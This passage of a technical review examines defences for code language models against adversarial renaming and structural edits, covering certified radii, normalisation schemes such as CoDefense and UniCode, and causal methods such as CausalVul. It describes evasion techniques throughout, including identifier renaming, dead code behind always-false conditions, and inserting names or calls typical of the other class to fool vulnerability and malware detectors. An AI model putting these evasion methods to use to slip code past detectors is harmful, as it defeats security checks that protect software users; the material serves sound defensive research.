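*Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) argues that even valid certificates guarantee less than people think. A certificate gives a distance within which the model's answer won't change, but it doesn't show whether the answer is right or whether someone has already attacked the input. The paper's extreme example is a classifier that always gives the same answer with a probability of 0.75, which would receive a certificate for every input but be useless.

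StarCoder comes fairly close to this in Han and colleagues' tests. Its average radius was 1.74, compared with 1.61 for CodeT5, so its predictions were more stable even though its accuracy of 49.01% was no better than guessing.

A wrong answer on an attacked program can also be certified. Suppose an attacker renames six of a function's ten identifiers, and the model then gives the same wrong answer for 90 of the 100 copies. By the calculation above, that answer has a certified radius of 2. In the published tests, ENBECOME reported a radius only if the voted answer matched the correct label. A deployed system doesn't have the correct label, so it would have to report the radius whether or not the answer was correct.

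Cullen and colleagues add that certificates can help attackers rule out places to search. An attacker who learns that a function has a radius of 2 knows to start with three renames. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

Cullen and colleagues accept that partial protection is better than none, but worry that the word "guarantee" will lead users to neglect other defences. They also consider the argument that researchers aren't responsible for such expectations, since certificates are still meant for technical users, but reply that the systems will spread to people who don't know the limits. ENBECOME's abstract gives some support to their worry. It describes changes to no more than 1.63 identifiers as "provably ineffective", but 1.63 is an average, and a function with a radius of 0 has no guarantee.

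Cohen and colleagues made a better argument for certificates in 2019. Tests against known attacks can't rule out a stronger one, and researchers had already broken many defences that had looked good in tests. A valid certificate covers every attack of a given kind, including those nobody has invented yet. The guarantee also applies in reverse, from an edited program back to the original. If a program arrives with a radius of 2 and the attacker changed at most two names, the original would have got the same voted answer, although that answer may still be wrong for other reasons.

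For code, this argument holds only if attackers stay within the assumed limit on the number of renames, and they have little reason to. Cullen and colleagues suggest paying attention when a certificate is missing, which may be the most practical use of the radius. A team could send functions with a radius of 0 to a reviewer and accept the voted answer for the rest, without treating that answer as proven.

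## Reducing every variant to one standard form with CoDefense and UniCode

ENBECOME classifies many altered copies of a program. Normalisation instead converts each program to a single standard form before classification. If every version an attacker can produce has the same standard form, the attack has no effect. LEO already standardises names in this way. It is hard to give all of the attacker's versions the same form without also giving that form to programs that should get different answers.

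CoDefense normalises structure as well as names. UniCode normalises only names, and then has a language model choose new ones.

### Two renamed functions become identical

A simple normaliser numbers the names in the order in which they first appear. Take a C function that adds up prices:

```c
int total(int *prices, int n) {
    int sum = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < n; i++)
        sum += prices[i];
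    return sum;
}
```

An attacker could rename everything in it:

```c
int flush(int *mp3, int inverse) {
    int queue = 0;
    for (int buf = 0; buf < inverse; buf++)
        queue += mp3[buf];
    return queue;
}
```

The normaliser turns both versions into this:

```c
int func1(int *var1, int var2) {
    int var3 = 0;
    for (int var4 = 0; var4 < var2; var4++)
        var3 += var1[var4];
    return var3;
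}
```

The classifier now receives the same text in both cases, so it gives the same answer regardless of its weights. The defender doesn't have to know which version is the original or whether any of the names look strange.

A small structural edit can break this scheme. If the attacker adds `int unused = 0;` at the top of the function body, that variable becomes `var3`, the sum becomes `var4` and the loop counter becomes `var5`, so the classifier receives different text. The normaliser also needs a rule to delete unused variables, another to convert every loop to the same kind, and so on for every edit the attacker might make.

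### The condition for robustness

Wang, Alhanahnah and colleagues (2022) worked out in *Robust Learning against Relational Adversaries* when this kind of defence is guaranteed to succeed. They describe an attacker by a relation R, the set of all pairs (x, z) in which one permitted rewrite turns program x into program z. The attacker can chain any number of rewrites. In the paper's example, a `for` loop becomes a `while` loop, then C's `printf` becomes C++'s `cout`, then 0 and 1 become `false` and `true`. T(x) is the set of all programs the attacker can reach from x. The size of the change is unlimited, whereas SPACE limits the length of a shift and ENBECOME's guarantee limits the number of changed identifiers. The attacker also has the model's weights and knows the defence.

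The framework, called normalize-and-predict, uses a normaliser N both in training and afterwards. Training solves

min over f of Σ L( f(N(x)), y )

where f is the classifier, L the loss and y the correct label. The answer for a new program x is then f(N(x)). It is safe from the attacker if

N(z) = N(x) for every z in T(x)

because f then receives the same input for x as for every z. The proof is no longer than that, and it holds for any classifier without sampling or estimated probabilities. It also avoids the search that makes adversarial training slow. A program that uses ten library functions, each available in three interchangeable versions, has 3¹⁰ or 59,049 variants. Adversarial training has to search them for the worst one, while a normaliser reduces them all to one.

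A good normaliser gives the same standard form to programs that the attacker can turn into one another, and merges as few other programs as possible. A normaliser that turned every program into an empty file would be perfectly robust but useless, because the classifier could then give only one answer.

### When merging costs accuracy

Merging programs that all have the same correct label need not reduce accuracy, but it does if a feature that the attacker can change is also useful evidence for the label. Wang and colleagues give the example of two library functions that do the same job, only one of which requires authentication. Most malware authors use the one without authentication because it is more convenient, so a call to it is a sign of malware.

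Suppose that 100 programs use the plain function and 80 of them are malicious, while another 100 use the secured one and 10 of them are malicious. A classifier with no other evidence is right about 80 programs in the first group and 90 in the second, or 85% overall. But switching any of these programs to the other function would change the classifier's answer. Robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly under every permitted edit, is therefore 0%. Normalisation merges the two groups into one with 90 malicious and 110 harmless programs, so the classifier does best by labelling every program harmless. Its ordinary and robust accuracy are then both 55%. A real classifier would have other evidence, so it would lose less ordinary accuracy.

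For rewrites that work in both directions, reducing variants to one standard form never lowers the best robust accuracy that any classifier could achieve. Suppose a classifier gives different answers for two programs that an attacker can convert into each other. An attacker who can turn a third program into one of them can also turn it into the other, so the third program's answer isn't stable either. All of these programs already count as failures, so giving the whole group a single answer cannot add failures. This result only covers the best possible classifier, and a particular network may still learn less well from normalised code.

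One-way edits are harder to handle. An attacker can always add code to a general-purpose function, and the result could be harmless or malicious depending on the addition. If the original function and both edited versions had to share one answer, it would be wrong for at least one of them. For these edits, Wang and colleagues recommend adversarial training on the normalised programs instead of a broader normaliser.

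### Tests with an attacker who knows the rules

Computing an exact standard form can be very hard, so Wang and colleagues built an approximate normaliser for C++. It counts features such as `for` loops, C-style input and output calls and Boolean variables, then repeatedly applies any rewrite that lowers the total until none does. For example, the total for a program with two `for` loops and one `printf` might fall from 3 to 0 in three rewrites. Two versions of a program can stop at different points and so end up with different standard forms.

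The test was authorship attribution on 1,632 files by 204 programmers who all solved the same eight contest problems. The models trained on solutions to seven problems and had to identify who wrote each solution to the eighth. They were an LSTM, a network that processes a sequence step by step, and a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Both are older designs than CodeBERT. The attack searched through sequences of rewrites from a list of 42 rewrites. The normaliser covered 35 of them. The table shows accuracy.

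| Test | LSTM | LSTM, adversarial training | LSTM, normalised | Random forest | Random forest, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.4% | 76.7% | 78.7% | 90.4% | 76.1% |
| 35 rewrites, attacker unaware of the normaliser | 21.1% | 30.8% | 73.7% | 13.2% | 72.3% |
| 35 rewrites, attacker aware of it | 21.1% | 30.8% | 71.2% | 13.2% | 70.5% |
| All 42 rewrites, attacker aware of it | 0.9% | 25.2% | 49.9% | 1.0% | 37.3% |

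These results are more convincing than those for CodeDenoise and ENBECOME because the attacker who knew about the defence ran every trial edit through it. This knowledge gained the attacker only about two percentage points. Adversarial training did much worse, partly because the full attack was too slow to use in training. The retrained LSTM was right about 60% of the time against the weaker attack it had trained on, but only 30.8% against the full one. Its training took more than 20 days, while normalisation added less than 12 hours.

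The 35 covered rewrites lowered accuracy by 7.5 points for the LSTM and 5.6 for the random forest because the normaliser is only approximate. An exact one would have removed their effect entirely. The seven uncovered rewrites lowered accuracy by another 21.3 points for the LSTM and 33.2 for the random forest, and Wang and colleagues report that the attack used these seven most of the time.

Normalisation also lowered accuracy on unattacked files, by 9.7 points for the LSTM and 14.3 for the random forest. Against an aware attacker limited to the 35 rewrites, normalisation therefore raises the LSTM's overall accuracy only if the attacker has edited more than about 16% of the files. For the random forest, the threshold is about 20%. Few services receive that many attacks, but a defender may still accept the loss if a missed attack does more harm than an ordinary error.

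A second test used Windows programs, each represented by the library calls it contained, out of a possible 22,761. Wang and colleagues merged the equivalent calls in each of nearly 2,000 groups, so the representation recorded only whether a program used any call in a group. They used adversarial training to handle added calls, which are a one-way edit.

| Detector | Malware missed, no attack | Malware missed, under attack | False alarm rate |
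|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 6.2% | 100% | 10.0% |
| Adversarial training only | 5.8% | 27.9% | 12.1% |
| Normalisation and adversarial training | 5.0% | 5.5% | 11.9% |

Merging equivalent calls reduced the detector's performance very little here, perhaps because the other calls contained enough evidence. The substitution rules are also exact, since a program either uses a call from the group or doesn't. But the rules came from experts who knew which Windows calls were equivalent, and an attacker could still evade the detector by using an equivalent call missing from their list.

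### CoDefense

CoDefense applies the same scheme to pre-trained code models. It normalises the original training set, trains the model on the result, and then normalises each input before the model classifies it, so the training code and the inputs have the same form. Tian and colleagues designed CoDefense to normalise code at several levels of detail because some attacks change larger units of code than others. The paper appeared online in August 2025 and in print in March 2026.

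The paper lists fourteen earlier attacks on code models, and all but one rename variables. Many of these also insert code that never runs or rewrite the program's structure. The exception, StyleTransfer, makes only these last two kinds of edit. Tian and colleagues tested CoDefense against StyleTransfer and two renaming attacks, ALERT and WIR-Random, which they consider the strongest of the four black-box attacks that only rename. They left out attacks that need access to the model because these are hard to transfer to other models and tasks. They count CODA among these, so they did not test CoDefense against it, although MARVEL and ENBECOME were both tested on it.

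CoDefense stopped an average of 95.33% of attacks across 27 test scenarios, which combined three models, three tasks and three attacks. If this is a plain average over the scenarios, CoDefense must have stopped at least 86% of StyleTransfer's attacks, even if it stopped every attack by the two renaming methods. It is therefore one of the few defences with good results against an attack that doesn't rename anything.

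CoDefense was also 85.86% more time-efficient than adversarial training. If that means it took 85.86% less time, it would finish a ten-hour adversarial training job in about 1.4 hours. This is plausible because applying fixed rules to a program is much faster than searching for edits that mislead a model.

The experiments cover only edits that preserve behaviour. Tian and colleagues assume that other tools, such as vulnerability scanners or test suites, will catch edits that change it, so they excluded an attack that inserts calls to faulty or non-existent library functions. This assumption is reasonable for a model that summarises code, but less so for a defect detector, which should itself catch such calls.

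### UniCode

Code with every name removed creates a problem for CodeBERT and its relatives, which learned from programs with meaningful names. A function full of `var1` and `var2` looks unlike most of that code. UniCode, which its developers released in December 2025, therefore puts new names in. According to the *UNICODE* release, it works like this:

1. UniCode replaces all identifiers with placeholders, including function names, and leaves the structure of the code as it is.
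2. A large language model reads the result and chooses a meaningful name for each placeholder from its context.
3. The defender fine-tunes the code model on programs that have gone through both stages. New inputs go through the same stages before the model classifies them.

For the function that adds up prices, the language model might choose the names `sumArray`, `values`, `length`, `total` and `i`. It should choose the same names for the attacked version, because the two versions are identical after the first stage.

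UniCode replaces every name in the code before a model reads it, so it requires no knowledge of the attack. EP-Shield and CodeDenoise have to identify which names are suspicious, and they miss some. UniCode argues that renaming can push code outside the training distribution, and that there are too many possible names for fixed rules to anticipate. The defence would work even if the first claim were wrong. For example, the attack that renamed `b` to `h` probably left the program looking quite ordinary, but UniCode would still replace `h`.

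The protection depends on the second stage assigning the same names to the same placeholder code every time. Language models usually generate words partly at random, so a variable could be named `total` in one run and `result` in the next. An attacker can't control the new names by renaming variables, but they could submit the program repeatedly until the classifier makes a mistake. A defender could prevent this by turning off the randomness, or by storing the names chosen for each placeholder program and reusing them.

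UniCode's evaluation covered three tasks (clone detection, vulnerability prediction and defect prediction) and four models (CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT, CodeT5 and the newer CodeT5+). The six baselines included MARVEL and CodeDenoise, as well as ALERT and CODA, which are attacks and presumably supplied examples for adversarial training. UniCode's average improvement over the baselines ranged from 9.86% to 46.1%.

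However, another method did at least as well as UniCode in more than one test case in six. This is surprising because UniCode discards every name. If its first stage were complete and its second repeatable, no renaming attack could change an answer, and no other defence could have a lower attack success rate. Either the attacker's edits still affected some answers, or the comparison also included mistakes that UniCode makes without an attack.

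How much normalisation lowers accuracy on ordinary code is harder to judge. The *UNICODE* release lists an accuracy for each model, such as 63.76% for CodeBERT in vulnerability prediction. The 2022 ALERT study reports the same figure for CodeBERT without a defence, so the listed accuracies probably describe the models before normalisation.

UniCode also takes more computation than placeholders alone, because a language model has to process every training program (21,854 for vulnerability prediction and 27,058 for defect prediction) and then every program that anyone wants to classify. The software uses a model hosted by an outside provider, such as DeepSeek or GPT-4o mini, so a company would have to send its private code to that provider or adapt the software to use its own model.

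### What names contribute on honest code

Sometimes a name is the only evidence of a bug. Suppose a program calls `sleep(timeout_ms)`, and `sleep` expects a number of seconds. The name shows that the programmer passed milliseconds and that the program will wait a thousand times too long. Normalisation changes the call to `sleep(var1)`, which looks fine. UniCode's language model can't restore the lost information, because it never receives the old name. It might well choose `seconds`, which suits the call and makes the bug harder to find.

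New names can still help a classifier by describing what the rest of the code does in words it knows from training. But the language model bases these names on the placeholder code and its general knowledge of programming, so they can't contain anything that only the programmer knew.

Part of the performance loss comes from a mismatch between training and use. In tests by Yefet and colleagues, hiding all variable names lowered code2vec's performance only about half as much when the names were also missing from its training data.

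Gonçalves (2025), in the Porto master's thesis *Robustness of AI Models in Software Vulnerability Detection*, found a similar trade-off in a newer model, a vulnerability detector based on Llama 3.2. Adding a layer that standardises code at the moment of classification made the detector more resistant to identifier edits but lowered its overall accuracy. Fine-tuning on adversarial examples worked better, bringing accuracy under attack to about the level for unedited code. Wang and colleagues found the opposite for authorship, but their attacker searched for new edits against the finished model. Gonçalves generated adversarial examples with the thesis's own rewriting tool, SCoPE2, and a model trained on one tool's edits has an advantage when it is tested on more of them. Gonçalves concludes that no single defence is enough and recommends combining several.

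Code search models also depend heavily on names. *CLARC* (2026), a benchmark for finding C and C++ code that matches a description, includes versions of the code with neutral names and with random ones. Every model, including those that scored highest on ordinary code, did worse with neutral names than with the original names, and worse still with random ones. OASIS, which was trained on data augmented to make the model more robust, lost the least among the open models.

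The loss can be small in other tasks, as it was when ENBECOME misspelled most of the names in CodeBERT's defect detection test. The losses of 10 to 14 points in authorship attribution are probably near the other extreme, because the model has to recognise a programmer's style, which the normaliser is designed to remove. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2023) points out that names can mislead a model but can also express what a program means, so it uses causal methods to separate the two effects instead of deleting names altogether.

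### Rewrites that no rule covers

UniCode does not change program structure, so if an attacker reverses a condition or changes a loop, the edit still reaches the classifier. CoDefense covers some structural edits, but no list of rules can cover them all. If a normaliser gave two programs the same form exactly when they were equivalent, we could decide equivalence by comparing the forms. No procedure can do this for every pair of programs. For any program P, "run P, ignore its output, then print 1" is equivalent to "print 1" exactly when P eventually stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program.

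A defender needs only to cover the rewrites that attackers use, which is a smaller problem. But attackers can choose their rewrites after the defender has fixed the rules. A normaliser can easily delete code that follows `if (0)`. An attacker could instead write

```c
if (x * (x + 1) % 2 == 1)
```

where `x` is an unsigned integer. One of two consecutive numbers is always even, so their product is too, and the code after this condition never runs. A rule could cover this particular condition, but there are endless others. The Strike attack has an even simpler way around such rules, because it adds lines that look like a developer's temporary checks. If those lines run, a normaliser can't delete them just because they are unnecessary.

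More aggressive rules are more likely to merge programs that behave differently. For example, `i <= n` and `i < n + 1` are equivalent for whole numbers unless `n` is the largest value its type can hold, in which case `n + 1` overflows and the second condition can fail. A normaliser that rewrote the second as the first would remove this bug before the defect detector received the code, even if nobody had attacked the program.

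## Removing the model's reliance on names with causal methods

UniCode and CoDefense rewrite every program so that an attacker's choices don't reach the classifier. Causal methods leave the program unchanged and try to change which features the classifier relies on. They are based on the observation that a name can appear in vulnerable code throughout the training data without causing the vulnerability. Researchers have shown fairly convincingly that detectors depend on such names, and even on layout, but it is less clear that causal methods remove this dependence.

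### How a name becomes a false clue

Suppose the training data come from two projects with 500 functions each. In the first, the programmers are careful and rarely call a variable `tmp`, and 10% of the functions are vulnerable. In the second, the programmers are hurried and often use `tmp`, and 50% of the functions are vulnerable.

| | With `tmp` | Of these, vulnerable | Without `tmp` | Of these, vulnerable |
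|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful project | 100 | 10 (10%) | 400 | 40 (10%) |
| Hurried project | 400 | 200 (50%) | 100 | 50 (50%) |
| Both together | 500 | 210 (42%) | 500 | 90 (18%) |

Within each project, functions with the name `tmp` are no more likely to be vulnerable than other functions, but in the combined data they are more than twice as likely. The project is a confounder because it influences both the names and the share of vulnerable functions, which creates a misleading correlation between them. The name `tmp` is a spurious feature because it correlates with the label without causing it.

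A model trained on these data gains accuracy by using `tmp`, as long as new functions come from the same two projects. It will do worse on a third project with different naming habits. An attacker can also make a vulnerable function look safer by renaming one variable.

### Intervening on the name

Ordinary training estimates P(Y|X), the probability of the label Y among functions that happen to have the feature X. The causal question is how likely Y would be if somebody gave a function the feature X regardless of which project it came from. Statisticians call this an intervention and write it as do(X). They can often calculate its effect from existing data with the adjustment formula:

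P(Y | do(X)) = Σz P(Y | X, z) · P(z)

Here z runs over the values of the confounder, which are the two projects, and P(z) is each project's share of all functions. For functions with `tmp`, the sum is 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.50 × 0.5, or 30%. For functions without `tmp` it is also 30%, so the apparent effect of the name disappears. The 42% was misleading because four fifths of the functions with `tmp` came from the hurried project, whereas the formula gives each project a weight of one half.

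The result is correct only if z accounts for everything that influences both X and Y. The usual test for this is the "backdoor criterion", which is unrelated to backdoor attacks. Under this criterion, z must block every path between X and Y that begins with an arrow into X, and it must not include anything that X causes. The data must also contain the necessary combinations of X and z. For example, if the careful project had never used `tmp`, nobody could estimate how often its functions with `tmp` would be vulnerable.

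The formula is somewhat different for a defect detector because the detector's input is a whole function. X stands for the function, and z stands for the names or style in which somebody might have written it. The formula averages the detector's outputs over many possible choices of names.

### A detector that depended on layout

*Broken Promises* (Imgrund, Ganz et al., 2023) measures how far vulnerability detectors depend on coding style, control flow and naming. In one example, a C function from PHP's source code converts a variable without checking its type. LineVul, a detector based on a pre-trained language model, correctly flagged the function but highlighted a harmless line that fills a matrix with zeros. The tokens with the highest attention scores in that line included `{{` and `}}`. Together with `float`, they had occurred 198 times in vulnerable training functions and 67 times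 in clean ones. After the researchers changed the layout and wrote some numbers differently, LineVul labelled the function clean, although the bug was still there.

The main test used Big-Vul, a large collection of C and C++ functions. The table shows balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracies on vulnerable and clean functions, so guessing gives 50%. ReVeal and CGIN are networks that process code as a graph.

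| Test code | LineVul | LineVul trained on reformatted code | LineVul trained on separated tokens | CGIN | ReVeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 83.6% | 65.2% | 61.6% | 63.6% |
| Reformatted in Google's style | 59.0% | 68.4% | 65.3% | 63.4% | 63.5% |
| Variables renamed, comments removed | 50.4% | 55.8% | 60.3% | 58.0% | 62.3% |
| Obfuscated | 52.1% | 57.3% | 60.7% | 59.4% | 50.5% |
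| Causal accuracy | 58.7% | 67.5% | 65.0% | 61.6% | 64.2% |

Reformatting the code lowered LineVul's score by 34 percentage points without changing any names, so the layout of the original functions must have revealed many of the labels. The effect of names is harder to isolate because the renaming test also removed the comments. When LineVul was trained on reformatted code, its score fell about 13 points between the second and third rows, which suggests that names and comments together matter a good deal.

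The last row applies the adjustment formula, which averages the model's answers on ten versions of each function and gives more weight to versions to which a language model assigns higher probability. Causal accuracy is therefore the accuracy of the combined answer, which would explain how ReVeal's causal accuracy can be higher than its accuracy on any single version. The adjustment accounts only for the rewrites in the test, and Imgrund and colleagues acknowledge that the list of possible artefacts could be endless.

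### Three countermeasures

The simplest countermeasure was to train LineVul on code in one uniform format, with the names left unchanged. This raised its causal accuracy from 58.7% to 67.5%, the best result in the study. The normalisation was only partial because the test code was not reformatted, so scores still differed between formatting styles. Reformatting the test code too would have given every style the same score. Oddly, the retrained model also did better on the original layout than on formatted code like its training data, which suggests that some artefacts remained.

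Another option was to split the code into tokens separated by spaces, which discards all layout. LineVul's accuracy then hardly depended on formatting, but it was only 65.2% on the original code.

CGIN is the most explicitly causal method. It uses attention scores to divide a function's graph into a causal part and a trivial part. Training pushes the prediction from the trivial part towards an even split between "vulnerable" and "clean". CGIN also combines each causal part with trivial parts from other functions and keeps the causal part's label, so that the trivial part stops being useful for prediction. CGIN's accuracy varied much less than LineVul's, but it was never high.

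The best evidence for reformatting comes from a dataset of Chromium and Debian functions. The original LineVul scored 50% on it, no better than guessing. Training on separated tokens raised the score to 55%, and training on reformatted code raised it to 64%. These functions came from outside the training data, so the improvement isn't just an effect of testing with the same rewrites.

### Names that belong to one project

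In *Unveiling Project-Specific Bias in Neural Code Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2022) looked more closely at names. They trained CodeBERT to detect vulnerabilities in functions from 700 GitHub projects. The model was 81.7% accurate on other functions from the same projects, but 64.0% on functions from 200 new projects.

To find out which tokens the model relied on, they used a method called integrated gradients. It moves in 50 small steps from a blank input x₀ to the real input x, and averages how strongly the model's output f responds along the way:

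importance = (x − x₀) · (1/50) Σₖ ∂f/∂x, with the slope taken at x₀ + (k/50)(x − x₀)

Names chosen by programmers made up 51.8% of the vocabulary but 86.9% of the most important 1% of tokens. In 48.1% of the functions, the three most important tokens were all such names. In one example, the bug was that the program never released the memory it had reserved with `malloc`, but CodeBERT gave almost all the weight to such names and hardly any to `malloc`.

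A further measure shows which words are likely to mislead a model. For a word w and a label l, with N projects in total, it is

Cond-Idf(w, l) = p(l | w) · log( N / number of projects that contain w )

If a name occurs in one of 700 projects and 90% of the functions containing it are vulnerable, its score is about 5.9 with natural logarithms. If `malloc` occurs in half the projects and 60% of the functions containing it are vulnerable, its score is only 0.4. Tokens with high scores also tended to be more important to CodeBERT. We would expect this if the model had learned from project-specific names, but the correlation alone can't establish that it did.

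The proposed remedy, batch partition regularisation (BPR), puts functions with similar control flow into the same training batch and pulls together the representations of functions that share a label. Because the names differ, this is meant to make the model learn from the common logic. Li and colleagues combined BPR with adversarial training and tested it on adversarial edits to functions from new projects. Accuracy was 61.5% without a defence, 63.3% with adversarial training alone and 64.8% with both.

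On unedited functions from new projects, the combination raised accuracy from 64.0% to only 64.7%, so the gap of nearly 18 points between familiar and new projects remained. Either BPR removes little of the reliance on names, or the projects differ in other ways that matter more.

### How CausalVul finds misleading names

CausalVul applies the adjustment formula more directly. *Towards Causal Deep Learning for Vulnerability Detection* (Rahman, Ceka and colleagues, 2024) introduces it with the example of `av_fft_init`, a function that Han and colleagues later used. CodeBERT gave the original function a 95% probability of being vulnerable. Renaming `s`, `nbits` and `inverse` to `out1`, `dst0` and `out0` lowered this to 23%.

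Rahman and colleagues describe the bug as a memory leak, while Han and colleagues describe it as a dangling pointer. In FFmpeg, `av_freep` also sets the pointer to null after freeing the memory, so the function may contain neither bug. If so, the label is wrong, and because there is no causal feature to find, a model could match the label only by relying on spurious features.

CausalVul's first phase tests whether a suspected feature is spurious by editing the code. Each edit must preserve what the program does, change the model's prediction and use only material from the training data. Random names had little effect, so Rahman and colleagues ranked variable names by frequency in vulnerable and in non-vulnerable functions. They then gave each test function names that were common in the other class and absent from its own. In a separate test, they inserted library calls typical of the other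 class behind a condition that is never true.

The table shows F1 scores on Devign, the collection of functions from FFmpeg and QEMU.

| Edit | CodeBERT | GraphCodeBERT | UniXcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Random names | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Five most common names from the other class | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Unused calls from the other class | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| Both kinds of edit | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.22 |

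An attacker could make these edits without querying the model. They would need only the training data, or something similar, and the correct label, which they know for their own code. That makes the drop in F1 more worrying than a similar drop from an attack that requires a long search.

The test with library calls is a less clear measure of reliance on spurious features, because some calls do make a vulnerability more likely, as Rahman and colleagues note. When such a call sits in code that never runs, the model may be failing to recognise that the code never runs, which is a different problem from relying on a meaningless name.

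### Training and averaging

CausalVul's second phase adds a small network to an existing code model. Training works as follows:

1. The code model turns a function x into its last-layer representation, R.
2. CausalVul selects another function, x′, with the same label. In one version, x′ is the function that shares the most misleading variable names with x. Other versions copy names or insert calls.
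3. The first four of the code model's twelve layers turn x′ into a second representation, M. Rahman and colleagues use early layers because these tend to represent simple features such as names.
4. The small network learns to predict the label from R and M together.

When the system classifies a new function, it computes R once and draws 40 training functions at random. The small network combines R with each of the 40 versions of M, and CausalVul averages the probabilities:

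P(y | do(x)) ≈ (1/40) Σᵢ P(y | R, Mᵢ)

If half of the draws gave a probability of 0.9 for "vulnerable" and the other half gave 0.4, the average would be 0.65, so the answer would be "vulnerable". This adds little work because the values of M don't depend on the new function and a defender could compute them in advance.

Training is intended to make M represent names and R represent the actual causes, so that averaging over many values of M cancels the influence of the names. But R still includes the names in the new function, including any that an attacker has chosen. Suppose the small network adds a score from R to a score from M. Averaging replaces the score from M with a constant, so a rename that lowers the score from R by 2 still lowers the total by 2.

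Any protection must therefore come from the training, where the choice of x′ causes another problem. Because x′ always has the same label as x, M can reveal the label through anything the early layers represent, including real signs of a vulnerability. The small network might then learn to ignore useful evidence in R along with the names. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that they can't be sure R contains the causal features, but point to the results as support.

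### CausalVul's results

The table shows F1 scores without and with CausalVul. Each row uses the version of CausalVul designed for that kind of edit, and the last two rows use the version that covers both names and calls.

| Test | CodeBERT | GraphCodeBERT | UniXcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devign, misleading names | 0.52 → 0.58 | 0.58 → 0.61 | 0.52 → 0.54 |
| Devign, misleading calls | 0.52 → 0.62 | 0.47 → 0.52 | 0.35 → 0.57 |
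| Devign, both | 0.52 → 0.55 | 0.45 → 0.54 | 0.22 → 0.31 |
| Trained on Devign, tested on Big-Vul | 0.11 → 0.12 | 0.11 → 0.11 | 0.10 → 0.12 |
| Trained on Big-Vul, tested on Devign | 0.08 → 0.17 | 0.10 → 0.12 | 0.07 → 0.18 |

On unedited Devign functions, this combined version raised the scores from 0.61–0.64 to 0.65–0.66. The scores are averages over three training runs. The direction of change is mostly consistent, but two other versions of CausalVul lowered GraphCodeBERT's score on misleading calls from 0.47 to 0.35 and 0.39. The third row's score of 0.52 for CodeBERT without CausalVul conflicts with the 0.33 that the same paper reports for that combination of edits.

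The paper's large relative gains start from very low scores. The "100%" improvement on edited Big-Vul functions is a rise from 0.05 to 0.10. The "200%" improvement on unseen projects, achieved with a version of CausalVul that targets calls, is a rise from 0.07 to 0.21.

A more serious problem is that F1 rewards a detector for flagging more functions. If a share p of the functions is vulnerable, a detector that flags every one of them scores

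F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

Roughly half of the functions in Devign are vulnerable, so this detector would score about 0.67, which is higher than every Devign score in the table, with or without CausalVul. An increase from 0.52 to 0.58 could therefore mean that the model recognises vulnerabilities better or that it labels more functions vulnerable. Rahman and colleagues show that CausalVul gave vulnerable functions higher probabilities, which fits both explanations. They also count the edited functions that only CausalVul classified correctly (298 for CodeBERT on Devign, for example), but not those that only the original model classified correctly.

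On Big-Vul, where 5.8% of the functions are vulnerable, flagging every function gives an F1 score of 0.11. Models trained on Devign with CausalVul scored between 0.11 and 0.13 on Big-Vul, so they showed almost no ability to recognise vulnerabilities in unseen projects. Balanced accuracy, which Imgrund and colleagues used, would have been more informative because flagging every function always gives 50%.

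### CausalCode and retraining

Rahman and colleagues considered randomising the spurious features in the training data and retraining the model, but decided this would take too long for large models. CausalCode, a framework presented in June 2025, takes a similar approach. It generates "intervention examples", which are training programs edited to break the correlation between spurious features and labels.

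In the two-project example, suppose a defender gives the name `tmp` to a random half of each project's functions and removes it from the rest, without changing the labels. The functions with `tmp` now include 25 vulnerable ones from the careful project and 125 from the hurried one, which is 150 out of 500, or 30%. The rate is the same for functions without `tmp`. The adjustment formula gave this result by calculation, while the edits produce it in the data, so the model has no correlation between `tmp` and the label to learn.

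CausalCode also uses a regulariser, an extra term in the training loss. It favours invariant representations, which change little when only a spurious feature changes. A common way to do this in general is

Loss = CE( f(x), y ) + CE( f(x′), y ) + λ · ‖ r(x) − r(x′) ‖²

where x′ is an edited copy of program x, r is the representation, CE is the cross-entropy and λ sets the strength of the extra term. Without that term, the model could classify both copies correctly but still rely on different evidence for each. The term makes this costly by penalising the distance between the two representations.

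The developers tested CausalCode with CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT on four software engineering tasks, and report that it improved robustness more than the best existing methods. The framework can also be used with other models and tasks. Its two parts closely resemble data augmentation and representation smoothing, so the causal reasoning matters mainly for deciding which features to edit.

All of this happens during training, and afterwards the model runs as usual, as it does with BPR. CausalVul also needs training, but it averages over 40 functions each time it classifies a new one.

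### Useful names and unlisted confounders

Later in 2024, *Snopy* (Cao, Sun and colleagues) criticised CausalVul for treating variable names as spurious. Their example is a Linux kernel function in which `uri_len` holds the length of an address. The function stores `uri_len + 3` in an eight-bit field, which can't hold more than 255, and uses that field to decide how much memory to reserve. If the length is 300, the field holds 47, and the function reserves 48 bytes but copies all 300 bytes of the address into them. Cao and colleagues argue that the name `uri_len` helps a detector recognise the danger.

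The variable's name is useful evidence, and Imgrund and colleagues say that random names remove some causal information. But the name doesn't cause the overflow, which would still happen if the variable were called `x`. The call that copies `x` bytes would still show that `x` is a length. A defender who expects renaming attacks has reason to prefer that evidence because the attacker can't change it as easily.

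CausalVul leaves the names in R, so the objection also applies less to it than to UniCode. Rahman and colleagues anticipated the worry that ignoring spurious features would reduce performance on ordinary code, and answered that F1 rose instead. It is not clear that the rise reflects better detection, so this reply doesn't settle the worry.

Cao and colleagues' other criticism is harder to answer. CausalVul can adjust only for features somebody has thought to test, and writing hundreds of program variants to test every feature isn't practical. Variable names and library calls were sensible choices, but testing them would not have revealed LineVul's dependence on layout.

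Snopy tries to avoid this by learning which features are causal and which are spurious. For each vulnerable training function, it uses the patch that fixed the bug to keep only the relevant statements. A graph network then separates causal from spurious parts, much as CGIN does, and stores spurious parts from earlier functions to combine with new ones. On Big-Vul, Snopy reached an F1 score of 41.9%. Judging by the reported improvement, it would have scored about 29% without the causal step.

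This is a substantial gain in detection, but Cao and colleagues didn't test renamed code or compare Snopy with CausalVul. They also split the data at random, so functions from the same project could appear in both the training and test sets. Project-specific names would still have helped the model, so a high score doesn't show that it had stopped using them.

### Disagreements about the causal graph

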